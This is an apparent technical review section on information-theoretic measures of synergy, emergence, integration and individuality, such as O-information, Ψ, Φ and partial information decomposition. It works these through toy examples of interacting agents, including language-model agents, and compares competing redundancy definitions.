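The theorem for constant responses depends on additive Gaussian noise. The hidden coordinator follows the same rule in every round, yet its three agents score −1, because their digits are not Gaussian and the third digit is not a sum of shocks. Language-model agents also choose among discrete texts and actions, and their responses to a prompt need not be additive. For them, a negative score does not rule out a constant shared influence.

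### How common synergy is

Synergy is common in randomly drawn systems, so finding it is not striking on its own. *Statistical Dark Matter* samples such systems and reports that Ω is negative, meaning synergy dominates, in about 63% of the volume of all possible correlations among three Gaussian variables. This share rises quickly with the number of variables. At eight variables, finding one Gaussian system with a positive Ω took more than 1,000 draws.

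For two-valued variables, the paper proves that the average score of a randomly drawn distribution falls without limit as the number of variables grows. When every distribution is equally likely, its formula gives an average of about −0.05 bits for three variables and −1.6 bits for ten. But when three two-valued variables have only pairwise influences, synergy dominates in 45% of systems and redundancy in 55%, over the range of influences that the paper examines.

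A randomly drawn distribution is a poor model of ten agents, however. It usually makes all the variables depend on each other in some arbitrary way, whereas agents with no contact and no shared input are independent and score exactly zero. *Statistical Dark Matter* leaves open how common synergy is in real systems, and notes that biological evolution may favour redundancy because it protects against errors. Still, once agents are known to depend on each other in some complicated way, a negative score adds little evidence that the dependence is organized or useful, because most complicated dependence would produce a negative score.

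Common statistical tools can also miss synergy. *Statistical Dark Matter* sampled distributions with interactions among three or more variables, then fitted models that contain only pairwise interactions. The fitted models matched the original means and covariances to within about 1% on average, but their Ω was consistently higher. A higher Ω could mean extra redundancy or missing synergy. The sum of TC and DTC, which measures total dependence, was lower in the fitted models, which points to missing synergy. The gap in Ω grew with the number of variables. Factor analysis, which explains many variables through a few hidden ones, showed the same pattern as the number of factors fell.

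The exclusive-or triple is the simplest example of synergy that a pairwise model misses. Every pair of its variables is independent, so the model treats them as three independent coin flips and gives a score of zero instead of −1. Fitting a tree is worse, because a tree's score cannot be negative. Trees remain popular because a computer can find the best one quickly, while finding the best general network is computationally hard.

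### Behaviour and mechanism

*Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes higher-order mechanisms from higher-order behaviours. A higher-order mechanism is a rule by which three or more parts interact jointly, and it cannot be broken down into pairwise influences. A higher-order behaviour is a pattern in the data that appears in the whole but not in the parts. The paper's example of behaviour without mechanism is a set of three magnetic spins, each pointing up or down, where every pair tends to point in opposite directions. The three pairs cannot all do so at once, and this conflict makes the total correlation larger than the sum of the three pairwise mutual informations.

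The same thing happens with three agents that answer yes or no and each try to differ from the other two. If they never all give the same answer but are otherwise random, the six remaining patterns are equally likely. Their total correlation is 0.415 bits, while the mutual information of the three pairs sums to only 0.245 bits. Ω is −0.170 bits, even though each agent is only trying to differ from each of the others individually.

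Whether behaviour counts as higher-order also depends on the definition. Pérez-Reche's review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) points out that a model fitted only to the pairs reproduces the spin example exactly. By that standard, the example has no higher-order dependence, even though the whole exceeds the sum of its pairs.

Pérez-Reche describes several other ways that group effects can seem to appear without a group mechanism. The variables may share an environment, as in the three-variable model. The description may leave out a variable, which can make its separate links to several others look like a joint rule among them. The recording may also be too coarse. If agents exchange messages in pairs throughout a round but the log keeps only the state at the end, a series of pairwise exchanges can look like one group interaction.

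According to the review, a group mechanism's effect on behaviour depends on the form and sign of the interaction, which variables the description keeps, and the scale of observation.

Simulations show that the trace can still be informative. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (Robiglio, Neri and colleagues, 2024) simulates two models on networks of 200 nodes. In one, linked nodes tend to take the same state, and some groups of three have an additional tendency to all match. In the other, an infection spreads along links, and in some groups of three, two infected members can jointly infect the third. The paper applies a version of the O-information to what the other nodes add about a node's next state, beyond what that node's present state already shows.

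Groups of three showed net synergy whether they had a three-way rule, had only pairwise links, or were chosen at random. The groups with a three-way rule showed clearly more once that rule was strong enough, but only in part of the range of settings. In the first model, the difference disappeared when the pairwise pull became strong enough to align the whole network.

These results suggest comparing groups within one system, since all three kinds of group would pass a test that only requires a negative score. Danovski, Meloni and Starnini (2026), in *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks*, found that even such comparisons can mislead. They replaced the infection model's three-way rule with a four-way rule, by which three infected nodes can jointly infect a fourth. Groups of three inside the four-node groups then showed more synergy than groups with only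 pairwise links, although no three-way rule was operating.

In a further test with only three-way group rules, Danovski and colleagues compared how well four measures distinguished sets of three to six nodes containing a genuine three-node group from random sets. Synergy, defined here as the information lost by leaving out the least important other node, worked best at three nodes and did worse as more were added. Mutual information and a sum of pairwise influences performed almost equally well at every size, so they could be used to detect a nearby mechanism but not to determine how many nodes it involved.

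The measures of synergy and mutual information told the two kinds of group apart better than pairwise measures only when they also discounted each node's own past. The study covers one infection model on random networks, with far more data than most agent logs contain. But it still gives a reason for caution about groups of agents, because if four agents share a discussion channel, any three of them may look like a separate unit.

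Pérez-Reche concludes that observations cannot identify a mechanism without further assumptions, detailed enough records over time, or interventions. Observations can sometimes exclude a mechanism, however. For example, net synergy among variables that meet the assumptions of the shared-environment theorem rules out a constant shared influence as the whole explanation.

Agent systems are easier to investigate than many natural systems because the log may contain the messages, and an analyst can change one and rerun the next step. In one group, two agents write random digits, and a third reads them and writes whether they differ. The digits have exactly the same distribution as those of the hidden coordinator's three agents, so both groups score −1. If the analyst flips the first agent's digit before the third agent writes, the third agent's answer changes only in the group where it reads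 the others' messages.

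## Measures of emergence and individuality built on the decomposition

The O-information takes no account of time. Several other measures do, by using the system's own future as the target.

Let Xₜ stand for the actions of all the agents in round t. The time-delayed mutual information,

I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁),

is the total information that the group's actions in one round carry about its actions in the next. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, explain that this covers everything the past carries into the future only if the next state depends on the present state alone. Language-model agents often have many earlier rounds in their contexts, so for them it usually covers only part.

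The time-delayed mutual information also includes the information each agent carries forward by itself. Measures of emergence and integration differ mainly in how they remove this information.

### Three tests for emergence

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, built a theory of emergence on the decomposition. It concerns macro signals, which are variables computed from all the agents together, such as the group's total error. A macro signal V is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no agent carries by itself:

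Un(Vₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) > 0.

This is the unique-information criterion. It compares V with the agents one at a time, so V can meet it even though V is computed entirely from their actions. Someone who knows only one agent's action may learn a good deal from V, although someone who knows all the actions would learn nothing more.

Rosas and colleagues call this causal emergence. When the data come from observation, however, "causal" means only that V helps to predict the future.

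The second test does not need a macro signal. Emergence capacity is the synergy between the agents' present states about their joint future:

Syn(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁).

With more than two agents, the emergence capacity includes all the information that no single agent supplies, even if two agents together can supply it. Rosas and colleagues proved that a system has an emergent macro signal exactly when this capacity is positive, and that no signal's unique information can exceed it. Their proof uses the complete list of the agents' actions as the signal, so the theorem does not guarantee an emergent signal any simpler than that list.

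Both tests require a redundancy function and the joint distribution of all the agents' states, which is hard to estimate for a large group. The third test, the practical criterion, avoids both requirements:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The first term measures how well the macro signal predicts its own future, and the sum adds up how well each agent alone predicts that future. For ten agents, the calculation takes eleven mutual informations, each between only two variables.

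A positive Ψ implies synergy. V is computed from the agents, so the agents together predict its future at least as well as V does. Subtracting every agent's own contribution removes everything that single agents supply, so Ψ cannot exceed the agents' synergy about V's future. That synergy cannot exceed the emergence capacity, because V's future is computed from the agents' future. The argument works for any redundancy function with a few basic properties, which MMI has.

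| Test | What it needs | Positive value | Zero or negative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence capacity | Joint distribution of all agents now and later; redundancy function | Some macro signal is emergent | Zero: no macro signal is emergent |
| Unique-information criterion | The same, and a macro signal | This signal is emergent | Zero: this signal is not emergent, though another may be |
| Practical criterion | Macro signal; its future paired with its own past and with each agent | Emergence capacity is at least Ψ | Inconclusive |

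Riedl's pairwise version of emergence capacity is easier to estimate, but a score of zero rules out less. Suppose three agents write random digits in every round, except that the parity of their sum (whether it is odd or even) never changes. The digits of any two agents carry no information about that pair's joint future, so every pair scores zero. The three together have 1 bit of synergy, and Ψ detects it if the macro signal is the parity.

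Rosas and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In downward causation, the group's joint state predicts what a particular agent will do, though no single agent's state does. In causal decoupling, the group's present collective properties predict its future ones. The three agents that preserve their parity are a pure case of decoupling, because their complete present state does not help predict any one agent's next digit.

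One of the paper's tests of the practical criterion used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. Some groups of cells form patterns that persist or travel across the grid. In each of 50,000 runs, two randomly chosen starting patterns faced each other on a grid of 225 cells, and the macro signal recorded which kinds of pattern were present. This signal predicted its own value 1,000 steps later better than the cells' separate predictions of that value added together, with Ψ = 0.58.

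### Three worked scores

In the first system, two agents each write a 0 or a 1 in every round. The digits are random, except that they match if they matched in the last round and differ if they differed. The macro signal is whether the digits match. It predicts its own future perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information, while neither agent's digit alone predicts it at all. Ψ is therefore 1 − 0 = +1.

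In the second system, ten agents all write the same digit, which is chosen at random at the start of a run and never changes. That digit is also the macro signal. It carries 1 bit about its own future, but each of the ten agents also carries 1 bit about that future, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9.

In the third system, each of three agents writes two digits. The first digit is the same for all three and never changes during a run. The second digits are random, except that their sum stays odd or stays even. The macro signal consists of the shared digit and the parity of the second digits, and carries 2 bits about its own future. Each agent alone provides the shared bit but no information about the parity, so Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1.

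| System (all figures in bits) | Signal about its own future | Sum over agents | Ψ | Synergy about the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that preserve only their parity | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Ten copies of one persistent bit | 1 | 10 | −9 | 0 |
| Three agents with a shared bit and a preserved parity | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The second and third systems both have negative scores, but only the third has any synergy. The formula subtracts the third system's shared bit three times, although that bit exists only once, and the two extra subtractions outweigh the synergistic bit. A negative score therefore means that repeated information is large compared with the synergy, which may or may not be zero.

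This matters most for agents that run on one model and read the same material, because they are the most likely to share information. Adding more of them makes the problem worse. If ten agents rather than three had a shared bit and a preserved parity, the score would be 2 − 10 = −8, even though there would still be one bit of synergy.

Rosas and colleagues encountered the problem in a simulation of ten flocking birds, where the macro signal was the flock's centre of mass. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled a slowly moving centre. The centre's past predicted its future well, but the predictive information summed over the individual birds was greater, so Ψ was negative. Rosas and colleagues treat this result as inconclusive.

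### What a positive score leaves open

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence as the theory defines it, but the agents may still have no contact with one another. In the earlier example, two isolated copies each keep writing their own random digit. If the macro signal is whether the digits match, it predicts its own future perfectly and neither digit alone predicts it, so Ψ is +1, as in the first worked system.

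The result does not depend on choosing parity as the signal. With the sum of the two digits, Ψ is +0.5. For ten isolated agents that repeat their own digits, the sum gives +1.94 bits, because its past predicts its future perfectly while each agent contributes only 0.08 bits. The score correctly shows that no single agent reveals the total, but this is true of almost any total of separate, slowly changing parts.

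A positive Ψ therefore needs the same baseline as pairwise synergy, which is the score the agents would get if each carried on alone. Riedl and Rosas report positive scores for language-model groups, using the total error as the macro signal, and list a null model for persistence among their robustness checks.

A shared input missing from the log can have a similar effect, as with the hidden coordinator. Suppose two agents each start with a random digit, and in every round both receive the same randomly chosen instruction to keep or flip it. Their digits then follow the same probabilities as in the first worked system, so Ψ is again +1.

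The macro signal must also be computed from the agents. *Reconciling emergences* points out that an unrelated signal passes the test trivially if it predicts itself. For example, the response time of an outside server may change slowly whatever the agents do. Ψ is then positive because the server's past response times predict its future ones and the agents' actions do not predict them.

### Correcting for repeated subtraction

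Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, repair the practical criterion by adding back what it subtracts too often. Information that all n agents share appears n times in the sum, which is n − 1 times too many. The first correction is therefore

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) × Red(X₁,ₜ, …, Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Red is the information about the signal's future that all n agents share. For the ten copies this gives −9 + 9 = 0, and for the three agents −1 + 2 = +1. The first worked system has no redundancy, so its score remains +1. All three scores now equal the synergy.

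Further corrections account for information that only some of the agents share. If one of the ten copies starts answering at random, Ψ is 1 − 9 = −8. No information is now common to all ten agents, so the first correction adds nothing. The second correction, which applies to groups of nine, adds back eight times the one bit that the remaining copies share, which brings the score to zero.

The price is that the analyst must choose a redundancy function after all. Sas and colleagues use MMI, which for a group of agents is the smallest amount that any of them supplies. With this choice, applying every correction reduces the formula to

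I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − maxⱼ I(Xⱼ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The corrected test requires only that the macro signal predict its own future better than the best single agent does, which is an easy condition to meet. The correction reduces missed synergy, but it also raises the score of the ten isolated agents that repeat their own digits from +1.94 to +2.63 bits, which makes the comparison with a null model even more important.

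In a repeat of the flocking simulation, the first correction raised the average score of birds that did not avoid one another from −1.39 to +0.66. With moderate avoidance, the score rose only from 0.63 to 0.777. After all the corrections, the flock without avoidance scored higher than the flock with moderate avoidance, reversing the original order. Sas and colleagues did not expect this and call for exploring the settings more finely before drawing a firm conclusion.

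They also analysed six recordings of ten fish swimming in a tank. They expected positive scores because the fish visibly moved as a school, but the average was −0.01. The first correction raised it to 0.98. This shows that shared information can lower a positive score to about zero, but the only independent evidence that the schools were emergent was how they looked.

### Integrated information and its decomposition

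An older measure subtracts something different. Whole-minus-sum integrated information comes from research on integrated information theory, and for two agents it is

Φ = I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁) − I(X₁,ₜ; X₁,ₜ₊₁) − I(X₂,ₜ; X₂,ₜ₊₁).

Φ needs no macro signal. It takes the information that the whole system's present state gives about its future and subtracts the information that each agent's present state gives about its own future. For two isolated agents that repeat their own digits, this gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so Φ avoids the positive score that Ψ gives despite the lack of contact.

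But Φ can be negative. If the two agents repeat the same digit, the whole carries 1 bit and so does each agent, so Φ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Critics have cited such results to reject the measure, since it is hard to say what negative integration would be.

Mediano and colleagues explain the negative values by decomposing the future as well as the past. An ordinary decomposition shows where information about the joint future comes from, but not where it ends up. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) presents an early version of the idea, pairing this forward decomposition with a backward one in which the future states are the sources and the joint past is the target.

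Integrated information decomposition combines the two by classifying information as redundant, unique to the first agent, unique to the second or synergistic, both in the past and in the future, which gives 16 combinations. For example, Syn→Un₁ is information that the two agents' past states supply only when taken together and that only the first agent's next state contains. Ordinary mutual informations and decompositions give 15 equations for the 16 unknowns. The sixteenth equation comes from a double-redundancy function, which measures the information that both agents carry in the past and both still carry in the future.

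Three systems of two-valued agents all have Φ = 1 but integrate information in different ways:

- The second agent copies the first agent's last digit, and the first writes a fresh random digit. All the information is Un₁→Un₂, a transfer from one agent to the other.
- The first agent writes whether the last two digits differed, and the second writes a random digit. All the information is Syn→Un₁.
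- The agents preserve only their parity. All the information is Syn→Syn.

Φ alone does not distinguish these three systems. Emergence capacity distinguishes the first from the other two, because a plain transfer involves no synergy. If one agent merely repeats another's message a round later, the repetition adds to Φ, and so counts as integration, but does not add to emergence capacity.

The decomposition also shows that Φ contains the synergy and the transfers, minus the Red→Red part. This is the information that both agents hold and both keep, and Φ subtracts it twice although the whole contains it once. Mediano and colleagues add it back. With MMI, the revised measure is

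Φᴿ = Φ + min I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁),

where the minimum is over every pairing of a past state with a future state, including an agent's own. For the two agents that repeat the same digit, every pairing carries 1 bit, so Φᴿ = −1 + 1 = 0. For the isolated agents that repeat different random digits, the smallest pairing carries nothing and the score remains zero.

Replacing Φ with the revised measure, Φᴿ, can reverse a conclusion about how integrated a system is. Mediano and colleagues varied the strength of the connections between regions in a computer model of the whole brain. Near the strength at which the model best matches recordings of awake people, average Φ over pairs of regions became sharply negative, while Φᴿ reached a strong positive peak.

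Transfer entropy, a common measure of one part's influence on another, has a related weakness. It is the information that one agent's past gives about another agent's future when the other agent's own past is already known. The decomposition splits it into four parts, only one of which is pure transfer. Transfer entropy can also miss dependence entirely. It is zero in both directions for the agents that preserve their parity, because neither agent's next digit is predictable. In *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) checked several measures of integration against individual parts of the decomposition and found that each measure responds to a different combination of parts. They concluded that the measures capture different things, rather than being better and worse estimates of one quantity.

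### Synergy across a partition

Integrated information theory now uses a more complicated measure than Φ. The calculation starts from the system's present state and finds the past and future states that it specifies most strongly. It then cuts the connections between groups of parts and measures how much less strongly the present state specifies those two states. The score for a cut is the smaller of the two reductions, and the aim is to find the cut across which the system is least integrated.

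Griffith also divides the system into parts but leaves its present state whole. His synergy is the information that all the parts carry about this state, minus their union information. The union information is the least that the parts could carry together, given how each one is individually related to the state. His four measures differ in which sources they use:

1. The first calculates the synergy of the past parts and that of the future parts, and takes the smaller. It is the closest to current practice in the theory.
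2. The second treats every past part and every future part as a separate source.
3. The third joins each part's past to its own future, so that it counts only information that goes beyond the separate parts followed through time.
4. The fourth counts only information that remains unavailable even when any one source is missing.

The two approaches disagree most clearly about two units that each copy the other's previous digit. The 2023 version of integrated information theory gives this pair an average score of 2, the highest of any pair in Griffith's comparison, but the pair's synergy is zero. Griffith argues that the information is never combined, and doubts that two identical brain hemispheres that only copied each other's states would share one experience. Proponents of integrated information theory can reply that each unit's next state depends entirely on the other unit, so cutting the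 connections would destroy everything the pair does.

The order reverses for a pair in which one unit becomes 1 only when both last digits were 1, and the other becomes 1 when at least one of them was. The 2023 measure is zero for this pair, but the pair has 1 bit of synergy.

For agents, the choice of measure depends on whether integration requires combining information or only exchanging it. Griffith's approach cannot detect a pure exchange. It treats the present state as a whole, and swapping digits changes only which agent holds which digit, so two agents that swap digits get the same value as two that each keep their own. Φ distinguishes these cases, giving 2 bits for the swap and zero when each agent keeps its digit.

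Griffith's measures never exceed a system's entropy, but some versions of the theory do. A system of two binary units has at most 2 bits of entropy, yet the 2014 version gives one such system an average of 2.207. Griffith's first measure was so strict that it gave zero for every example, so he based his main comparison on its past-facing half alone. The second and fourth measures need the union information of at least four sources, and calculating this is still a research problem. The third is usable now if the analyst divides the agents into two or three teams.

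### Where to draw the boundary

All these measures assume that we have already chosen which parts make up the system. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, ask instead which collection of parts should count as an individual. They propose that an individual is a collection that carries information from its own past into its future. They allow individuality to come in degrees and exist at several levels at once, as with an ant and its colony.

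An analyst draws a candidate boundary and calls everything inside it the system, S, and everything outside it the environment, E. Both are sources of information about the system's next state. There are then two ways to measure how far the system determines its own future:

A* = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ) = Unique to the system + Redundant

A = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ) = Unique to the system + Synergistic

Krakauer and colleagues call A* organismal individuality and A colonial individuality. A* measures all the information that the system's present state provides about its future, including information that the environment also provides. A measures only what the system's state adds once the environment is known. A therefore excludes redundant information but includes synergistic information, which is available only from the system and environment together. The difference, A* − A, is redundancy minus synergy.

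A third quantity, I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ), measures how much information the environment adds about the system's next state when the system's current state is already known. It is the sum of the environment's unique information and the same synergy.

The two measures can rank candidate boundaries in opposite orders. An example is a log in which ten agents repeat one random digit, while an eleventh writes whether its own last digit differed from a fresh random digit in its prompt.

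| Inside the boundary (figures in bits) | A* | A |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten copies | 1 | 0 |
| Nine of the ten copies | 1 | 0 |
| All ten copies | 1 | 1 |
| The eleventh agent | 0 | 1 |

One of the copies is more of an individual than the eleventh agent by A*, because its last digit predicts its next one and the eleventh agent's does not. A reverses the order, because nine other agents also have the copy's digit, so its own state adds nothing to the prediction, while the eleventh agent's last digit is essential for predicting its next one once the digit in the prompt is known.

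The measures also give different results for the ten copies. By A*, a single copy is as individual as the whole group. A is zero for any boundary that leaves out a copy and 1 bit for a boundary that includes all ten. Under A, redundancy therefore counts against treating a single copy as an individual, but not against treating the whole group as one individual.

This does not establish that the ten copies are one individual, since Krakauer and colleagues show that neither measure ever falls when the boundary expands. On both measures, two isolated agents that each repeat their own random digit each score 1 bit alone and score 2 bits together. An analyst looking only for the highest score could therefore always draw the boundary around everything in the log. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size.

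The paper also works through an example in which the system and its environment each have two possible states. When the environment is random and the two sources influence the system's next state only separately, A* and A are nearly equal. When the environment has a memory and the system follows it closely, A* is high and A is low. As the joint influence of the two sources grows, A* disappears unless the system also depends strongly on its own past, while A is highest when the separate influences are weak.

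Both measures depend on which states occur in the log. Suppose an agent repeats its last digit when a tool returns 0 and switches when the tool returns 1. If the tool returns 0 throughout the log, the agent seems only to repeat itself, and the log contains no synergy between the agent and its environment.

Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, address this by setting the states rather than observing them. They make every combination of system state and environment state equally likely, then calculate

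Flexibility = I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) − I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) − I(Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁).

The agent with the tool has a flexibility of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, whatever the tool returned in the log. The score cannot be negative, because the intervention makes the system and the environment independent.

Yang and colleagues prove that, under their chosen axioms, flexibility is the synergy between system and environment. Other definitions of synergy can give different values. As in the contract example, an agent that approves only when both its previous verdict and an outside verdict were approvals has 0.189 bits of flexibility but 0.5 bits of synergy under MMI.

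In a test on all 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of two-valued cells that follow simple local rules, average flexibility rose with the complexity of their behaviour. Mutual information calculated from simulated runs followed a similar trend, but for some rules it varied widely with the starting state. In models of gene regulation, feedback loops had the highest flexibility of the three-gene arrangements tested.

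Analysts who rerun language-model agents' steps with changed messages cannot make all contexts equally likely, because there are too many possible texts. They would have to choose a manageable set of contexts, and the flexibility score would depend on that choice.

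## How the verdict depends on the definition of redundancy

Emergence capacity, the corrected practical criterion and the revised Φ all require a redundancy function. Riedl's work uses MMI, but *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* reports at least 19 proposals and no consensus on which is best. Some of these functions give 1 bit of synergy for two agents that never influence each other, while others give none.

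### Why no function has won

Williams and Beer placed three requirements on a redundancy function. Changing the order of the sources must not change the redundancy. The redundancy of a single source must equal its mutual information with the target. Adding a source must never increase the redundancy, and must leave it unchanged if the new source contains one of the old ones.

Many functions, including MMI, meet these requirements, so researchers have proposed additional ones. A popular one is that no part of the decomposition may be negative. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) added the identity axiom in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*. Under this axiom, if the target lists the values of two sources, the redundancy must equal the mutual information between those sources, so two independent sources have no redundancy.

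Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no function can meet all these requirements for three sources. In their counterexample, the first two sources are independent fair bits, the third is the exclusive-or of those bits, and the target consists of all three.

1. Any two sources determine the third, so a list of two contains the same information as the full target. Any two are also independent. The identity axiom therefore gives every pair zero redundancy, and adding the third source cannot raise it.
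2. One source and the other two taken together have 1 bit of mutual information, so by the identity axiom they have 1 bit of redundancy about the target. Step 1 showed that none of this bit belongs to a smaller part. There are three ways to pick the single source, which makes three separate parts of 1 bit each.
3. All three parts count towards the redundancy among the three possible pairs of sources. That redundancy cannot exceed the 2 bits in the target, so some other part must be −1 bit or lower.

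The proof also assumes that redundancy stays the same when the target's values are renamed. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* makes this assumption explicit and gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which the conflict remains even without the requirement about adding sources and with the identity axiom weakened to independent identity. This weaker axiom requires only that independent sources have no redundancy about a list of their own values.

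A definition of redundancy that meets the first two basic requirements therefore cannot also satisfy all three of nonnegative parts, renaming and independent identity. All 19 functions in the review allow renaming. MMI also keeps the parts nonnegative, but it does not satisfy independent identity. This conflict does not arise with only two sources, so it does not restrict Riedl's pairwise measure.

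### Three other definitions

The original function of Williams and Beer is

Redundant = Σ p(y) min{ I(X₁; Y=y), I(X₂; Y=y) },

where I(Xᵢ; Y=y) = Σ p(xᵢ|y) log₂ [p(y|xᵢ)/p(y)] is the information source i gives about the particular outcome y. It takes the smaller contribution for each outcome before averaging, whereas MMI averages first, so the original function never gives more redundancy than MMI.

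Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, started from unique information instead. Their measure, known as BROJA after the five authors' initials, is

Unique₁ = min I_Q(X₁; Y | X₂),

where the minimum is over all joint distributions Q that preserve each source's own relation to the target. In words, it is what the first source adds to the second under whichever dependence between the sources makes that addition smallest.

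BROJA is motivated by decision-making. Suppose someone must choose an action whose payoff depends on the target. A source has unique information if, for some such choice, a person who sees only that source can expect a higher payoff than a person who sees only the other. Neither person sees both sources, so the dependence between the sources should not affect whether either one has unique information.

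Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, began with synergy and borrowed an idea from data privacy:

Synergistic = max I(V; Y),

where V is any signal computed from the two sources, possibly with added randomness, that is independent of each source taken alone. In words, synergy is the most that someone could publish about the target without revealing anything about either source.

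### The contract

The contract that goes through only if two independent reviewers both approve is an AND gate. The contract goes through a quarter of the time, so its outcome has 0.811 bits of entropy. If one reviewer refuses, the contract fails, while an approval leaves it with even odds. Learning one verdict therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so each verdict alone supplies 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The two verdicts together supply all 0.811 bits.

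Under MMI, 0.311 bits are redundant and the other 0.5 are synergistic. The Williams-Beer function and BROJA give the same figures, because the two reviewers have the same relation to the outcome.

For synergistic disclosure, the best signal is whether the two verdicts differ, which gives no information about either verdict alone. The contract has failed if they differ and has an even chance of having failed if they match. The signal lowers the average uncertainty from 0.811 to 0.5 bits, so the synergy is 0.311 bits.

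The other 0.5 bits fall in the part that corresponds to redundancy, but that part no longer has its usual meaning, since a single verdict supplies only 0.311 bits. The disclosure decomposition does not obey the standard two-source equations. Here its redundancy exceeds its synergy by 0.189 bits, whereas under the standard equations synergy exceeds redundancy by the same amount.

James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2017) object in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* that BROJA can introduce an artificial correlation between sources and so overestimate redundancy. They instead use simplified models that keep only some of the relations among the variables. They add the relation between a source and the target back to each model that lacks it, and measure how much the total information increases. The smallest increase is that source's unique information. For the contract, this gives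 each reviewer 0.230 bits of unique information and leaves only 0.270 bits of synergy.

### Two agents that ignore each other

The next case is a calculation for an idealized pair of agents, not an experimental result. It uses the isolated pair described earlier, in which each agent keeps writing its own random digit. As in emergence capacity, the sources are the two present digits and the target is the pair's joint next state, which is 00, 01, 10 or 11 with equal probability.

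Each digit supplies 1 bit about that state, and together they supply 2.

- **MMI:** The redundancy is min{1, 1} = 1. Each agent's unique information is 1 − 1 = 0, and the synergy is 2 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.
- **Williams-Beer:** Take the outcome 01. Seeing that the first digit is 0 raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information. Seeing that the second digit is 1 does the same. The smaller amount is 1 bit for every outcome, so the redundancy is 1 and the synergy is again 1.
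- **BROJA:** The target lists both digits, so each source's relation to the target already fixes how the two sources relate to each other. Only one distribution Q qualifies, the true one. Each agent's unique information is I(X₁; Y | X₂) = 1, the redundancy is 1 − 1 = 0, and the synergy is 2 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 0.

Synergistic disclosure gives 1 bit of synergy, because someone could publish whether the digits will match without revealing either digit.

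| Definition (bits, rounded) | Contract: redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic | Uncoupled agents: redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Williams and Beer | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| James and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Synergistic disclosure | 0.5 | 0 | 0.311 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

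Emergence capacity can therefore be positive without any coupling, even if the agents' memories are imperfect. When two agents are independent, their information about the joint future adds up, and the MMI synergy equals the smaller of the two amounts. If each agent repeats its digit only 90% of the time, each supplies 0.531 bits and MMI gives 0.531 bits of synergy. The MMI synergy is zero only if at least one agent's present digit carries no information about its next one, whereas BROJA gives zero synergy in all these cases.

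Riedl and Rosas list the use of two redundancy functions, MMI and the Williams-Beer function, among the robustness checks on the multi-agent results. Both functions give the same bit of synergy to the uncoupled agents, so agreement between them cannot rule out persistence as the source of a positive score. Riedl and Rosas also list a null model that preserves each agent's persistence, which can rule out that explanation.

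Harder and colleagues described a similar problem in 2012. In agent terms, their example has agent A repeat its own digit every round while agent B writes whatever agent C wrote in the previous round. The target is the joint next state of A and B, and the sources are their joint present state and C's digit. Under the Williams-Beer function, C's whole contribution is synergistic, although B merely copies C's digit. If A is left out of the analysis, the same contribution is entirely unique. An analyst could thus turn a transfer into synergy by adding an unrelated agent to the target.

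### Source and mechanistic redundancy

Harder and colleagues introduced the distinction between source redundancy, which comes from correlation between the sources, and mechanistic redundancy, as in the example of the contract's independent reviewers. They illustrate it with two dice. If the dice are independent and the target is their sum, the rolls have some redundancy, because a high roll on either die makes a high total more likely. Multiplying one roll by a larger number before adding reduces the redundancy. With faces numbered 0 to 5 and a multiplier of 6, the total identifies both rolls and the redundancy is zero. If the dice always match, the redundancy is about 2.58 bits whatever the multiplier, and all of it is source redundancy. Between these extremes the two kinds can be hard to separate, and the paper gives no general formula for separating them.

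The redundant bit that MMI assigns to the uncoupled agents fits neither description well. The agents' digits are independent, and each part of the target depends on only one of them. Harder and colleagues argue that in such cases the sources supply the same amount of information but not the same information. James and colleagues also consider two unique bits the more intuitive answer.

There is, however, an argument for the redundant bit. Call the four joint states A, B, C and D. The first digit shows whether the next state is in {A, B} or {C, D}, and the second shows whether it is in {A, C} or {B, D}. If the next state is A, both digits rule out D, so they have that exclusion in common. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* describes this as one reason some researchers reject independent identity.

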